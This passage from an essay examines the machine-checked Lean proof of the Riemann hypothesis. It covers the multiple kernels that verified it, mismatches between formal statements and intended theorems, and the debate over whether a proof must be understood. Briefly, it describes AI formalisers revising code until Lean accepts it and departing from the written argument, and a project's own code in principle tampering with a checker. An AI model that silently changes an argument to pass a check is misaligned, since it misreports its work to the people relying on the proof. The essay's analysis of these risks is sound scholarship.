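Alpöge writes in the note that he published no paper because he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. He had generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages for his own amusement, but thought it would be inappropriate to post something so unreadable.

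The code proves five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis exactly as Mathlib defines it. Alpöge's own files define the other four statements, including the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT rebuilt all the files without errors on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists his results. He also compared his 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, so nobody had tampered with the definition of the zeta function. Rubinstein finished a separate rebuild at the University of Waterloo the next day. Dozens of other people also compiled the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that all of them obtained the same export, a file containing the complete proof in a form that other checkers can read.

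To check that the code proves the right theorem, members of the community wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. They compared it with Alpöge's theorem using `comparator` and a separately written comparison tool in con-leche. Both comparisons showed that he had proved Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The five theorems use only the three standard axioms.

Many kernels then checked the proof itself. The table below gives their results. The first four come from Sutherland, the con-ron result from the Lean and Mathlib communities, and the last two from Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

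| Kernel | Programming language | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Rust | accepted the export in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | accepted the export in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | accepted all files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a time limit |
| con-ron | Rust | accepted the export |
| Tenet | C# | accepted the proof |
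| tenet-jvm | Java | accepted the proof |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could neither accept nor reject the proof because they did not support one type of definition in it, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. He had also compiled the files with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault that Trail of Bits had found. That fault could not have affected nanoda, which does not run on Lean, and con-leche ran on a later version of Lean in which the developers had fixed it.

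On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct" and that all four of Buzzard's criteria were satisfied. Their certificate does not mention the generalised hypothesis, but independent checks cover it for Dirichlet *L*-functions. Sutherland confirmed all five theorems with his comparison and the kernels he ran, and Rubinstein confirmed them by running nanoda. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (nasqret, 2026) also records that all five matched the challenge file and that two independent kernels accepted them.

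The evidence for the generalised hypothesis is slightly different because its definition came with the proof, whereas Mathlib's experts had vetted the definition of the Riemann hypothesis before the release. The new definition is short enough for a specialist to read, but it does not cover Dedekind zeta functions or automorphic *L*-functions, two larger families for which number theorists have made similar conjectures. Alpöge expects his method to extend further with more time.

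Sernau's shorter version of the proof, released on 25 November, is much easier to check. Jay reports that an ordinary 12-core machine can build it in one or two hours, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud computer. Rubinstein checked the short version with six kernels, and all accepted it. The short version also makes it less likely that the original succeeded only by exploiting an obscure bug, since the exploit would have had to survive a complete rewrite. But Sernau and Claude worked from the original, so this is weaker evidence than a second proof found independently.

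### Who checks the checker?

A sceptic might say that all these programs only push the problem back. The argument goes as follows:

1. A machine check justifies belief in a theorem only if we have good reason to trust the checker.
2. Only another check can give us that reason.
3. We then need good reason to trust the other check.
4. The series of checks either goes on forever or returns to a checker we have already used.
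5. In both cases, we have no good reason to trust any of them.

So a machine check never justifies belief in a theorem.

It is hard to reject the first premise after the bugs of 2026, which are a reason for doubt even on Burge's view.

The second premise is too strong, because we can have evidence that a checker is reliable without having verified it. We can read its code, test it on invalid proofs, and compare its results with those of other checkers. If kernels written by different people in C++, Rust and Java all accept an invalid proof, they must have separate bugs or share one. Such a joint failure becomes less likely as the kernels become more different.

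The sceptic has a better case against con-leche, because Lean's official kernel checked its correctness proof. If the official kernel has a bug, it might have accepted an invalid proof that con-leche is correct. The checks are therefore circular, as the fourth premise predicts. But con-leche would still help. It would accept an invalid proof of the Riemann hypothesis only if the official kernel had wrongly accepted con-leche's correctness proof, con-leche actually had a bug, and Alpöge's code triggered that bug. One can also check con-leche's correctness proof with nanoda, which is outside this circle.

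Some assumption has to remain, however many checkers people write. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary mathematics can't prove its own consistency. The correctness proof for con-leche therefore assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Mathematicians who work in ordinary set theory already make a similar assumption, though it is slightly weaker if they don't use inaccessible cardinals.

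The fifth premise would also rule out every other way of checking mathematics. An editor relies on a referee's competence, and we could ask who checked the referee. Someone who rereads a proof relies on their own memory and attention. If a justification has to start from something beyond all doubt, nobody has ever been justified in believing a theorem with a long proof. Because of this regress, machine checking cannot provide certainty, but that is no reason to trust a machine check less than a referee.

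A more practical worry is that the author's code might interfere with the checker. Compiling a Lean project runs programs that come with the project, and a malicious one could in principle alter the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities dealt with this by running their checks on the export, which contains definitions, statements and proofs as data but no programs to run. That stops the author's code from tampering with the checker, but it doesn't remove the checker's own bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the Collatz bug could fool `comparator` too.

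The checks of the Riemann proof used several kernels, but they also had Claude in common. Claude helped to find the proof, wrote con-leche and its correctness proof, and ran the checks for both Sutherland and Rubinstein through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche had been the only checker. But nanoda and the official kernel predate con-leche, Sutherland and Rubinstein published their logs or scripts, and dozens of people repeated the build.

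### What people still have to trust

Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of these checks still relies on several things:

- the consistency of Lean's logic with its three axioms, or of the set theory that con-leche's correctness proof assumes
- at least one kernel that judged the proof correctly, together with the compiler, operating system and processor it ran on
- the program that exported the challenge file, since a mistake there could change the statement that the comparison tools used
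- the people who reported the results, unless one repeats the checks
- the definitions in Mathlib that give the formal statement its meaning

The risk from hardware and compilers is tiny here, because the checks ran on different machines and in several languages. Sutherland's instructions let anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space repeat the main checks without compiling the proof, so relying on other people's reports is mostly a convenience. But running another kernel provides no evidence that the definitions mean what mathematicians intend. Someone who knows both Lean and number theory has to read the definitions to check that.

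## Whether the checked statement is the intended theorem

People may want to know whether a formal proof makes the same argument as the written one, as well as whether its statement matches the theorem they had in mind. If the statements differ, the computer has checked some other theorem. The theorem is still established when only the proofs differ, but the written argument may be wrong.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

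On Xena, Buzzard gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that amounts to this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

The statement is false, even though the code compiles and looks right. Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement also has to require that *x*, *y* and *z* are positive.

A mistake that makes the statement false would do little harm if the intended theorem is already known, because nobody can prove a false statement and anyone who tried would soon see why. With an open problem, such a mistake is dangerous, because someone may "disprove" the conjecture by exploiting the error. A mistake that leaves a true statement easier to prove than the intended one is also dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

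Many such errors come from Lean's default values. A function in Lean must return something for every input, so 1/0 and a divergent infinite sum are both 0. Division of natural numbers rounds down. *ProofVMM* (2026) gives the example `(12 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 7) = 1`, which looks like a false claim about the seventh root of 12. Lean accepts it because 1/7 rounds down to 0 and 12⁰ = 1.

*Maestro* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that refuted 22 formal statements in published benchmarks, most of which had errors in the formalisation. One came from a university competition problem about a function *f*(*x*) = *c*₀ + *c*₁*x* + *c*₂*x*² + …, where every coefficient is 0 or 1 and *f*(2/3) = 3/2. The task was to prove that *f*(1/2) is irrational, but the formal version used `f 1/2`, which in Lean means *f*(1) divided by 2. Infinitely many of the coefficients must be 1, because a finite sum of powers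 of 2/3 has a power of 3 as its denominator and can't equal 3/2. The sum for *f*(1) therefore diverges, and Lean gives it the value 0, so the formal problem was to prove that 0 is irrational.

Careful human projects have mismatches too. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a 2017 observation about Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture. Hales bounded the density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where the constant *c* can depend on the packing. The intended, stronger statement has one constant for all packings. This mismatch does not affect the conjecture, because *c*/*r* shrinks to 0 for each packing as *r* grows.

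### The formal Riemann hypothesis

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is about every complex number *s* that satisfies three clauses:

- `riemannZeta s = 0`, so *s* is a zero of the zeta function
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`, which rules out −2, −4, −6 and so on
- `s ≠ 1`

The conclusion is `s.re = 1 / 2`, meaning *s* has real part 1/2. The zeta function is zero at the negative even numbers, so the statement would be false without the second clause.

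David Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis lacked the clause *s* ≠ 1, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean's version must have one. Nobody had chosen that value. It depended on a step in the construction that contains 1/(1 − *s*), which Lean evaluates as 0 when *s* = 1. If the resulting value of zeta had also been 0, then *s* = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

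Loeffler and Michael Stoll calculated the value in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* as (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. They also proved in Lean that it is not 0, so the original statement was correct, though only by luck. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that tests each clause of the formal statements, includes a Lean proof that the versions of the hypothesis with and without the clause *s* ≠ 1 are equivalent.

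Alpöge also wrote three statements about Dirichlet *L*-functions. These have series like zeta's, but with a repeating pattern, called a character, in the numerators. With the repeating pattern 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, for example, the series is

1 − 1/2ˢ − 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/6ˢ − 1/7ˢ − …

One statement is that these functions have no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. The other two are that every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2, one for all characters and the other only for primitive ones, whose pattern does not come from a shorter pattern.

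Artificial Wasteland found that the condition 0 < Re(*s*) excludes genuine zeros in both of the latter statements. For example, the pattern 1, 0 gives 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + …, which equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(*s*). The first factor is zero whenever *s* is a whole-number multiple of 2π*i*/log 2, or about 9.06*i*, so the function has an infinite column of zeros with real part 0. The *L*-functions of primitive characters have no such column, but some, including the five-term example above, are zero at *s* = 0. Changing < to ≤ would make both statements false.

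Leaving these zeros out does not weaken the result, because mathematicians' conjecture is only about zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. The upper limit excludes no zeros, since Mathlib contains a proof that these functions have none with real part 1 or more.

The file of Alpöge's own statements is the same in his original release and in Sernau's shorter version, but the two use different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the main definitions agree in both, but some of the definitions these depend on differ. He had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. The differences are unlikely to matter for the Riemann hypothesis, but identical files may not state the same theorem if the underlying definitions differ.

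### When the definitions are long

Anyone who knows a little Lean can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few minutes. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for sporadic groups that are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard wrote on 12 November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of those groups. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proved it.

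A proof that every finite simple group is on the list is evidence that the list's definitions are correct. If the definition of the Monster described some other group, the true Monster would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the proof would not reveal an entry that does not belong there.

A later project offers some further evidence that Axiom defined the Monster correctly. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes a formal proof that the Monster is the full symmetry group of an algebraic structure called *V*♮. The project took the Monster from Axiom's code and *V*♮ from a separate library, and had to prove that the two libraries' versions of a key object agree. If Axiom had defined the wrong group, the proof would probably have failed. But to know what the new theorem means, a reader now has to trust the definitions in both libraries.

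When OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, it made the formal statements easier to read by putting them in separate files. Kallel and El Louadi measured these files at 55.6 kilobytes, compared with 20.6 megabytes for the proofs. However, the files contain 218 definitions of their own. The file on the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a lattice nearest to a given point, defines its own Turing machines and version of the complexity class NP. OpenAI's records describe the release as "agent-reviewed", so they do not show that a human expert compared these definitions with the standard ones.

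Sometimes the code does not contain the paper's main theorem. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI released the code alongside the papers without claiming that it covered their main theorems.

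A theorem can also match its formal statement and still be narrower than people think. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) explains that the proof is for a fluid driven by an outside force, while most people take the Navier–Stokes problem to be about a fluid without one. The official prize problem includes both versions.

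### Ways to check a statement

One safeguard is to have other people fix the statement in advance. Mathlib already contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the proof. This protects well against choosing convenient wording, but not against honest mistakes, since the benchmark statements that Maestro refuted had also been fixed in advance.

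Public collections of formal conjectures extend this safeguard to other open problems, and later work can reuse their definitions. For example, the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A number is powerful if every prime in its factorization appears at least twice, as with 8 and 9. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) uses the exact definition of "powerful" from an existing formal statement of the conjecture, so nobody has to check that two definitions agree.

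Collections also improve as people and AI systems try to solve the problems in them. After Maestro refuted two statements in one benchmark, the benchmark's maintainers removed them. But a true statement that is slightly weaker than intended may remain uncorrected after many attempts, especially if it is still hard to prove. Some conjectures are also hard even to state formally. The Hodge conjecture is a famous problem in geometry, and a statement of it proposed for Google DeepMind's collection needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

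Another way to test a definition is to prove facts that should follow from it. For zeta, Loeffler and Stoll proved Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6, his product formula over the primes, and the equation relating ζ(*s*) to ζ(1 − *s*). Each of these makes a mistake in the definition less likely, but two simpler facts rule one out. Mathlib proves that its zeta function equals the usual infinite sum whenever the real part of *s* exceeds 1, and that it is differentiable at every complex number except 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so the definition must be right everywhere except at 1, where no value is right. Readers can therefore check the definition without following its construction.

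Few definitions have such a convenient test, and a badly chosen test shows little. Guu imagines a library in which `IsPrime` means "prime and greater than 3". Someone could then prove that every number satisfying `IsPrime` leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6, even though the primes 2 and 3 don't. Trying to prove that 2 satisfies `IsPrime` would expose the problem. A good set of tests therefore includes examples that should satisfy the definition and examples that shouldn't.

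AI models can help with the comparison. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that uses a language model to match the definitions and theorems in a paper with its Lean code. For about 92% of 98 items, the tool correctly classified how well the code covered the item. It is useful for deciding where to look, but with an error rate of about one in twelve, it can't settle whether a major theorem has the right statement.

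Results can be much worse when people rely on AI checks for a whole library. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, using other AI systems to check most of the translations. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but a member of the Lean community who examined them could not find an accurate one.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that only people can make the final comparison:

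1. To compare a formal statement with an informal theorem mechanically, a computer needs a formal version of the theorem.
2. Someone then has to ask whether that version is faithful, which is the original question again.
3. The series can end only when a person judges that some formal statement has the intended meaning.

The first two steps are right about proof assistants, which can only compare formal statements with one another. The third does not follow, because an AI model, like a person, can read ordinary mathematical language and judge whether a formal statement matches it. The reliability of that judgement has to be tested, and current results do not justify relying on it alone. Kallel and El Louadi also recommend using library definitions wherever they exist and recording which expert read the statement. Both practices would help even if AI models became better judges.

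### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

In autoformalisation, an AI system translates written mathematics into formal code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how this can turn a wrong proof into a correct one. They gave ChatGPT the theorem that if *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, then *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1. In their written proof, they factored *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and said that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the product is −1 but *p*(0) = 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1.

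They asked for a Lean version of this argument that compiles. ChatGPT produced one that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which is nonnegative when *x* ≥ −1, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong, as Pelc warned could happen.

An AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it can depart from the original argument, and must do so to succeed if that argument is wrong.

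The same paper compares OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version. One lemma concerns an operation that undoes differentiation in a fixed direction, for functions of two periodic variables. To control *m* derivatives of the result, the written proof uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses *m* + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both break a function into waves, each with a frequency *k*. Each derivative of the original function that we can control divides the bound on its waves by |*k*|. Undoing the differentiation can multiply the bound by |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by |*k*|ᵐ. With *m* + 4 derivatives, the remaining bound is a multiple of |*k*|⁻³, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof relies on a general lemma that uses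 |*k*|⁻⁴ instead, so it needs one more derivative.

Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a bound involving the fluid's pressure, where both the inequality and the method of proof had changed. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and the short argument for four derivatives looks sound. These differences don't cast doubt on OpenAI's theorem, because the Lean proof reaches the final result without the stronger lemma. The functions in that lemma have infinitely many derivatives, so the Lean proof can use a fifth. But a mathematician who cites the four-derivative version is relying on the written argument, because the machine check doesn't cover that version.

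### What the computability theorem implies

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can resolve every ambiguity that arises in translation. In their example, an author takes a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients in *n* and at least nine other variables. The author defines *m* as the smallest natural number *n* for which the equation *p* = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, then sets *r* = 1/(*m* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

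The remark is trivial if *r* exists, but there may be no such *m*. For example, the simpler equation *x* + *y* − *n* = 0 always has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0, so no *n* qualifies and neither *m* nor *r* exists. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation would make *m* = 0 and *r* = 1. Lean would then accept the remark, although the definition behind it makes no sense.

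They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such polynomial, whether *m* exists. This remains true even if the algorithm can call on a perfect solution to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. More complicated definitions of the same kind make the problem harder, without limit. From this, they conclude that no system can, for every text, either translate it faithfully or correctly declare that no faithful translation exists.

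This is a worst-case result. The halting problem has no general solution either, but people regularly prove that particular programs stop. In a real paper, the author normally gives a reason why a newly defined number exists. An AI system can formalise that reason, report that it is missing, or say that it does not know. The theorem rules out only a system that always gives a correct answer, and people can't meet that standard either. The theorem doesn't bear directly on the Navier–Stokes mismatches, where the question was which argument the Lean code used.

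### Checking the written proof as well

An AI system can use formalisation to check a written proof if the formal version follows the original argument closely enough and the system reports every change. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking statistics papers, is designed to do this. Reviewers approve the formal statement before any proving starts, and the system counts a result as verified only if the formal proof follows the original paper's argument. It separately lists any fact the paper used without proof.

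*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that formalising the theorem, which concerns quantum interactive proofs, exposed a typographical error in one of its conditions. The printed theorem required a parameter *k* to be at least *md*, but a later step needs it to be at least 400*md*. The formal theorem has the corrected condition, so it deliberately differs from the printed one.

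*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes another case, in which the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days formalising almost an entire algebra paper. On the second day it found gaps in two of the written arguments that several AI reviews had missed, and it repaired them. But when the formalisation seemed finished, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two parts of the main theorem still relied on extra assumptions. Removing them took until the next day. Lean had accepted the version with the extra assumptions, just as it accepted the conditional proofs that Axiom's agents wrote.

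People who check written proofs can also make translation errors. In August 2026 an audit of OpenAI's ten results reported an apparently reversed condition in a proof about quantum games. The condition required an average probability of failure to exceed some threshold, and the proof marked failure with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned failure into success. The objection was reasonable for the formula without the bar, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that they withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

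## Whether a proof must be understood to count as a proof

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof, nobody could explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Some philosophers and mathematicians think this left the proof unfinished, while others think the proof was complete and that explaining it is a separate job.

### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. He compared a bare result to a printout of the first 10,000 primes, which people new to computers often make and then find they did not want.

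Thurston thought the controversy over the four colour theorem came from the same desire to understand. In his view, people had little doubt that Appel and Haken's proof was correct. He was only partly right, since some of Haken's audience in 1976 suspected an error in the printouts. Gonthier's formal proof has since settled that doubt, but it doesn't give a simpler reason why four colours are enough.

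Thurston meant more by understanding than following the steps. He listed seven ways to think about a derivative, including the slope of a tangent line, a rate of change, and what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. Their differences start to disappear once someone translates them into formal definitions, but a person who knows several will see uses they would miss if they knew only one.

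Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and published the most important ones in the usual formidable style. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it. Thurston thought good questions remained. He blamed papers that newcomers could not learn from, and a credit system that gave people little reason to stay once he had proved the main theorems.

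When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to about 1,200 people and gave many talks. Readers told him the notes were inspiring, but that a seminar could spend three weeks filling in the details of one section. These are one man's memories, and the two fields also differed in other ways. Still, correct, published proofs seem to have held back the study of foliations.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that Thurston was defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example of a great insight without a sufficiently complete proof. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they complained that he had steered the discussion away from reliability and the goal of a proof in the written record.

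Thurston said that he did not want to weaken the standard of proof. But he also claimed that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and the Italian geometers show that a whole field can do this and still accept false theorems. He supported work on formal proofs but considered them "mostly irrelevant" for the time being because they were out of reach, which is no longer true.

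### De Toffoli and Duede's argument

Thurston's essay is about what mathematicians want from a proof, and he does not claim that someone must understand an argument for it to be a proof. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) come closer to that claim. They distinguish logical proofs, which a mechanical procedure can check without any understanding, from intelligible proofs, which contain ideas that experts can grasp, explain to one another and use. In their view, a genuine proof is both logical and intelligible.

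The two notions used to go together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated derivation without first seeing why the theorem was true. AI systems now can. De Toffoli and Duede wrote this in September about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which they called an answer rather than a solution. After Alpöge's release, De Toffoli and Duede added a point about testimony. Together, the two essays support this argument:

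1. A proof gives people reasons to believe a theorem that do not depend on anyone's word, because in principle they can check it by themselves.
2. An argument can do this only if mathematicians can grasp it and share it.
3. Nobody can grasp Alpöge's code or explain it to a colleague.
4. So the code is not a proof in the full sense.

De Toffoli and Duede agree that a formal proof in Lean gives certainty, so the conclusion does not mean that the Riemann hypothesis might be false.

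De Toffoli and Duede grant that mathematicians take most theorems on trust, which is why they qualify their argument with "in principle". But a person can also check a Lean proof in principle. At 1,000 lines a day, a person would need about 48 years to read Alpöge's original and eleven weeks to read the code of Sernau's short version. These estimates are optimistic, because one line can stand for many steps. Still, someone with enough patience could confirm every step without relying on anyone's word, and might have no idea why the hypothesis is true. So an argument can free people from relying on testimony without being intelligible.

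De Toffoli and Duede could reply that nobody should trust a check like that. Thurston observed that people are usually bad at checking formal correctness but good at sensing where an argument might be weak. People therefore need to understand a proof to check it well. This explains why intelligibility seemed inseparable from proof for so long. It also suggests why there can now be proof without intelligibility, since a kernel checks formal correctness very well without any understanding of the ideas.

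### Is believing Lean an appeal to authority?

Someone who runs a kernel on Alpöge's proof has to trust the kernel, but does not have to take Alpöge's or Sutherland's word for it. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He was writing about OpenAI's 722 papers, a week before the Riemann proof.

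Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes nothing unless forced to. Lean automates the sceptic's part, but Friedman thinks mathematicians also need to play it themselves, because doing so corrects their intuitions. In an example he borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, you try to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, and your failure convinces you that a line can cross a circle at most twice.

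Friedman is right that a certificate does not produce this kind of conviction. But his standard is very demanding as an account of knowledge. It implies that nobody knows the classification of finite simple groups, since nobody has studied the whole proof. It is also reasonable to trust an authority when there is good evidence that it is reliable, and that evidence is better for a set of independent kernels than for the single referee mathematicians usually rely on. Friedman's scepticism is more useful as advice on how to learn a theorem than as a test of whether one may believe it.

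### Proofs whose ideas people understood

Mathematicians accepted the four colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups even though no one had understood any of the proofs in full detail. This seems to refute the view that a proof must be intelligible. Defenders of that view usually reply that people understood the ideas behind the proofs.

Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, makes this reply by ranking proofs on a staircase by how much of each a person has followed, with the least understood at the top. In Appel and Haken's proof the computer did the tedious part, but people had devised the strategy and could explain it. Haken said in 1978 that a computer could print the complete proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Hales's proof added a proof assistant, but people could still explain the strategy to one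 another. OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper stands higher because, as far as Gamburd knew, nobody had read it all. Above it he places proofs that no one could understand in a lifetime. Gamburd thinks mathematics changes character once understanding is lost, however much work machines did before that.

The reply is accurate about the four colour theorem. Discharging and reducibility take a few paragraphs to explain, and the thousands of cases add no further ideas. The reply is less reassuring about the classification of finite simple groups, because group theorists who understood the strategy still announced in 1983 that the proof was finished when a whole case was missing.

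Until recently, a long proof always came from someone with a plan, so mathematicians never had to decide whether to accept one without a plan. These cases therefore fit the view that understanding is required no better than the view that it merely always came along with the proof. The Riemann proof is a better test, because if number theorists stop writing "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" before anyone has explained the proof, then understanding was not a condition of acceptance.

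It is an imperfect test, because Alpöge had a plan. According to Fukui, he set out to adapt Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, number systems built from polynomials. But Claude chose a decisive parameter in the argument, and Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered the surrounding mathematics.

### Treating truth and understanding separately

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. Torres reports that Aaronson also thought mathematicians would not be satisfied with 17 million lines of code and that extracting the ideas would take years. Kevin Buzzard seems to take a similar view. His four questions about a Lean proof do not include whether anyone understands it, and he took the theorem's truth for granted when he said that nobody knew why it was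 true.

Fukui develops the position in most detail. He divides a referee's work into five tasks: judging whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters, whether others can understand it, and who deserves credit. A kernel does the first completely and helps with the second. Fukui calls what remains after a machine check an "understanding debt". Mathematicians still need to understand the proof if they want to use its ideas elsewhere, but the theorem is true even if they never do.

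Understanding depends on the audience, which is a good reason not to make it a condition of proof. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. With other parts it was the other way round. If an argument had to be understood to be a proof, the same argument would be a proof for one group before it was a proof for the other. Alpöge's files would also become a proof once someone understood them, even though their text would be unchanged.

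De Toffoli and Duede could say that on that day someone will have written a new, intelligible proof, and that the Lean files will be its certificate. That is a coherent way to use the word "proof", but it leaves little disagreement about the facts. Both sides hold that the hypothesis is true, that nobody can fully explain it, and that someone should. Fukui's separation is clearer for deciding whether to rely on a theorem, but De Toffoli and Duede have a point about whether someone has solved a problem. They quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar Millennium Prizes, as saying it wants a proof of Navier–Stokes because a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

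### Tao on digesting a proof

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the Fields medallist Terence Tao (2026) asks what should happen after someone finds a proof. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and argues that it is too crude. Pursuing only that goal produces wrong proofs, so someone has to verify them. Verified proofs may be incomprehensible, so someone has to write them up clearly. Even a clear paper achieves little until other mathematicians absorb the result into their own work. Finally, important results should enter the textbooks, each with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao calls this last stage canonicalisation and considers it the most valuable.

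Thurston gives a small example of what the last stage can achieve. Before mathematicians had the word "manifold", an author might have had to state that at least one of ten determinants was not zero to say that the solutions of some equations formed a smooth space. Experts may have learned nothing new from the word, but it made the idea much easier to pass on.

Tao calls the later stages digestion and wants mathematicians to give more credit for them and less for being first to a proof. In *If math is more than proof*, the video maker Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that a new proof used to earn.

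AI systems write clean prose, but Tao finds that they often dwell on trivial points and rush through the new idea. He also warns that a proof can be too polished. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps in an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Tao learned how Jean Bourgain thought by working through Bourgain's difficult papers, and he reproduces a page covered in his own frustrated notes.

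Tao calls a proof "incomplete" if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. He means that the work on the theorem is unfinished. The word is a little misleading, because mathematicians normally call a proof incomplete when it has a gap, and a machine-checked proof has none.

On 20 November Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results, starting with the best digested:

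- Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy help from AI, had written a readable proof that the Euler equations for a frictionless fluid can break down in finite time.
- Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. People could read the paper, and its strategy was clear: find an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one lies close to it. But it still needed a proper write-up.
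- Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean.

All three came with Lean proofs, so the order does not depend on how certain the results are. It also does not depend on whether AI helped. In September, Buckmaster had explained over the phone some key ideas of an earlier AI-assisted proof about fluids, and Tao (2026) called this "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities".

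### Explaining the Riemann proof

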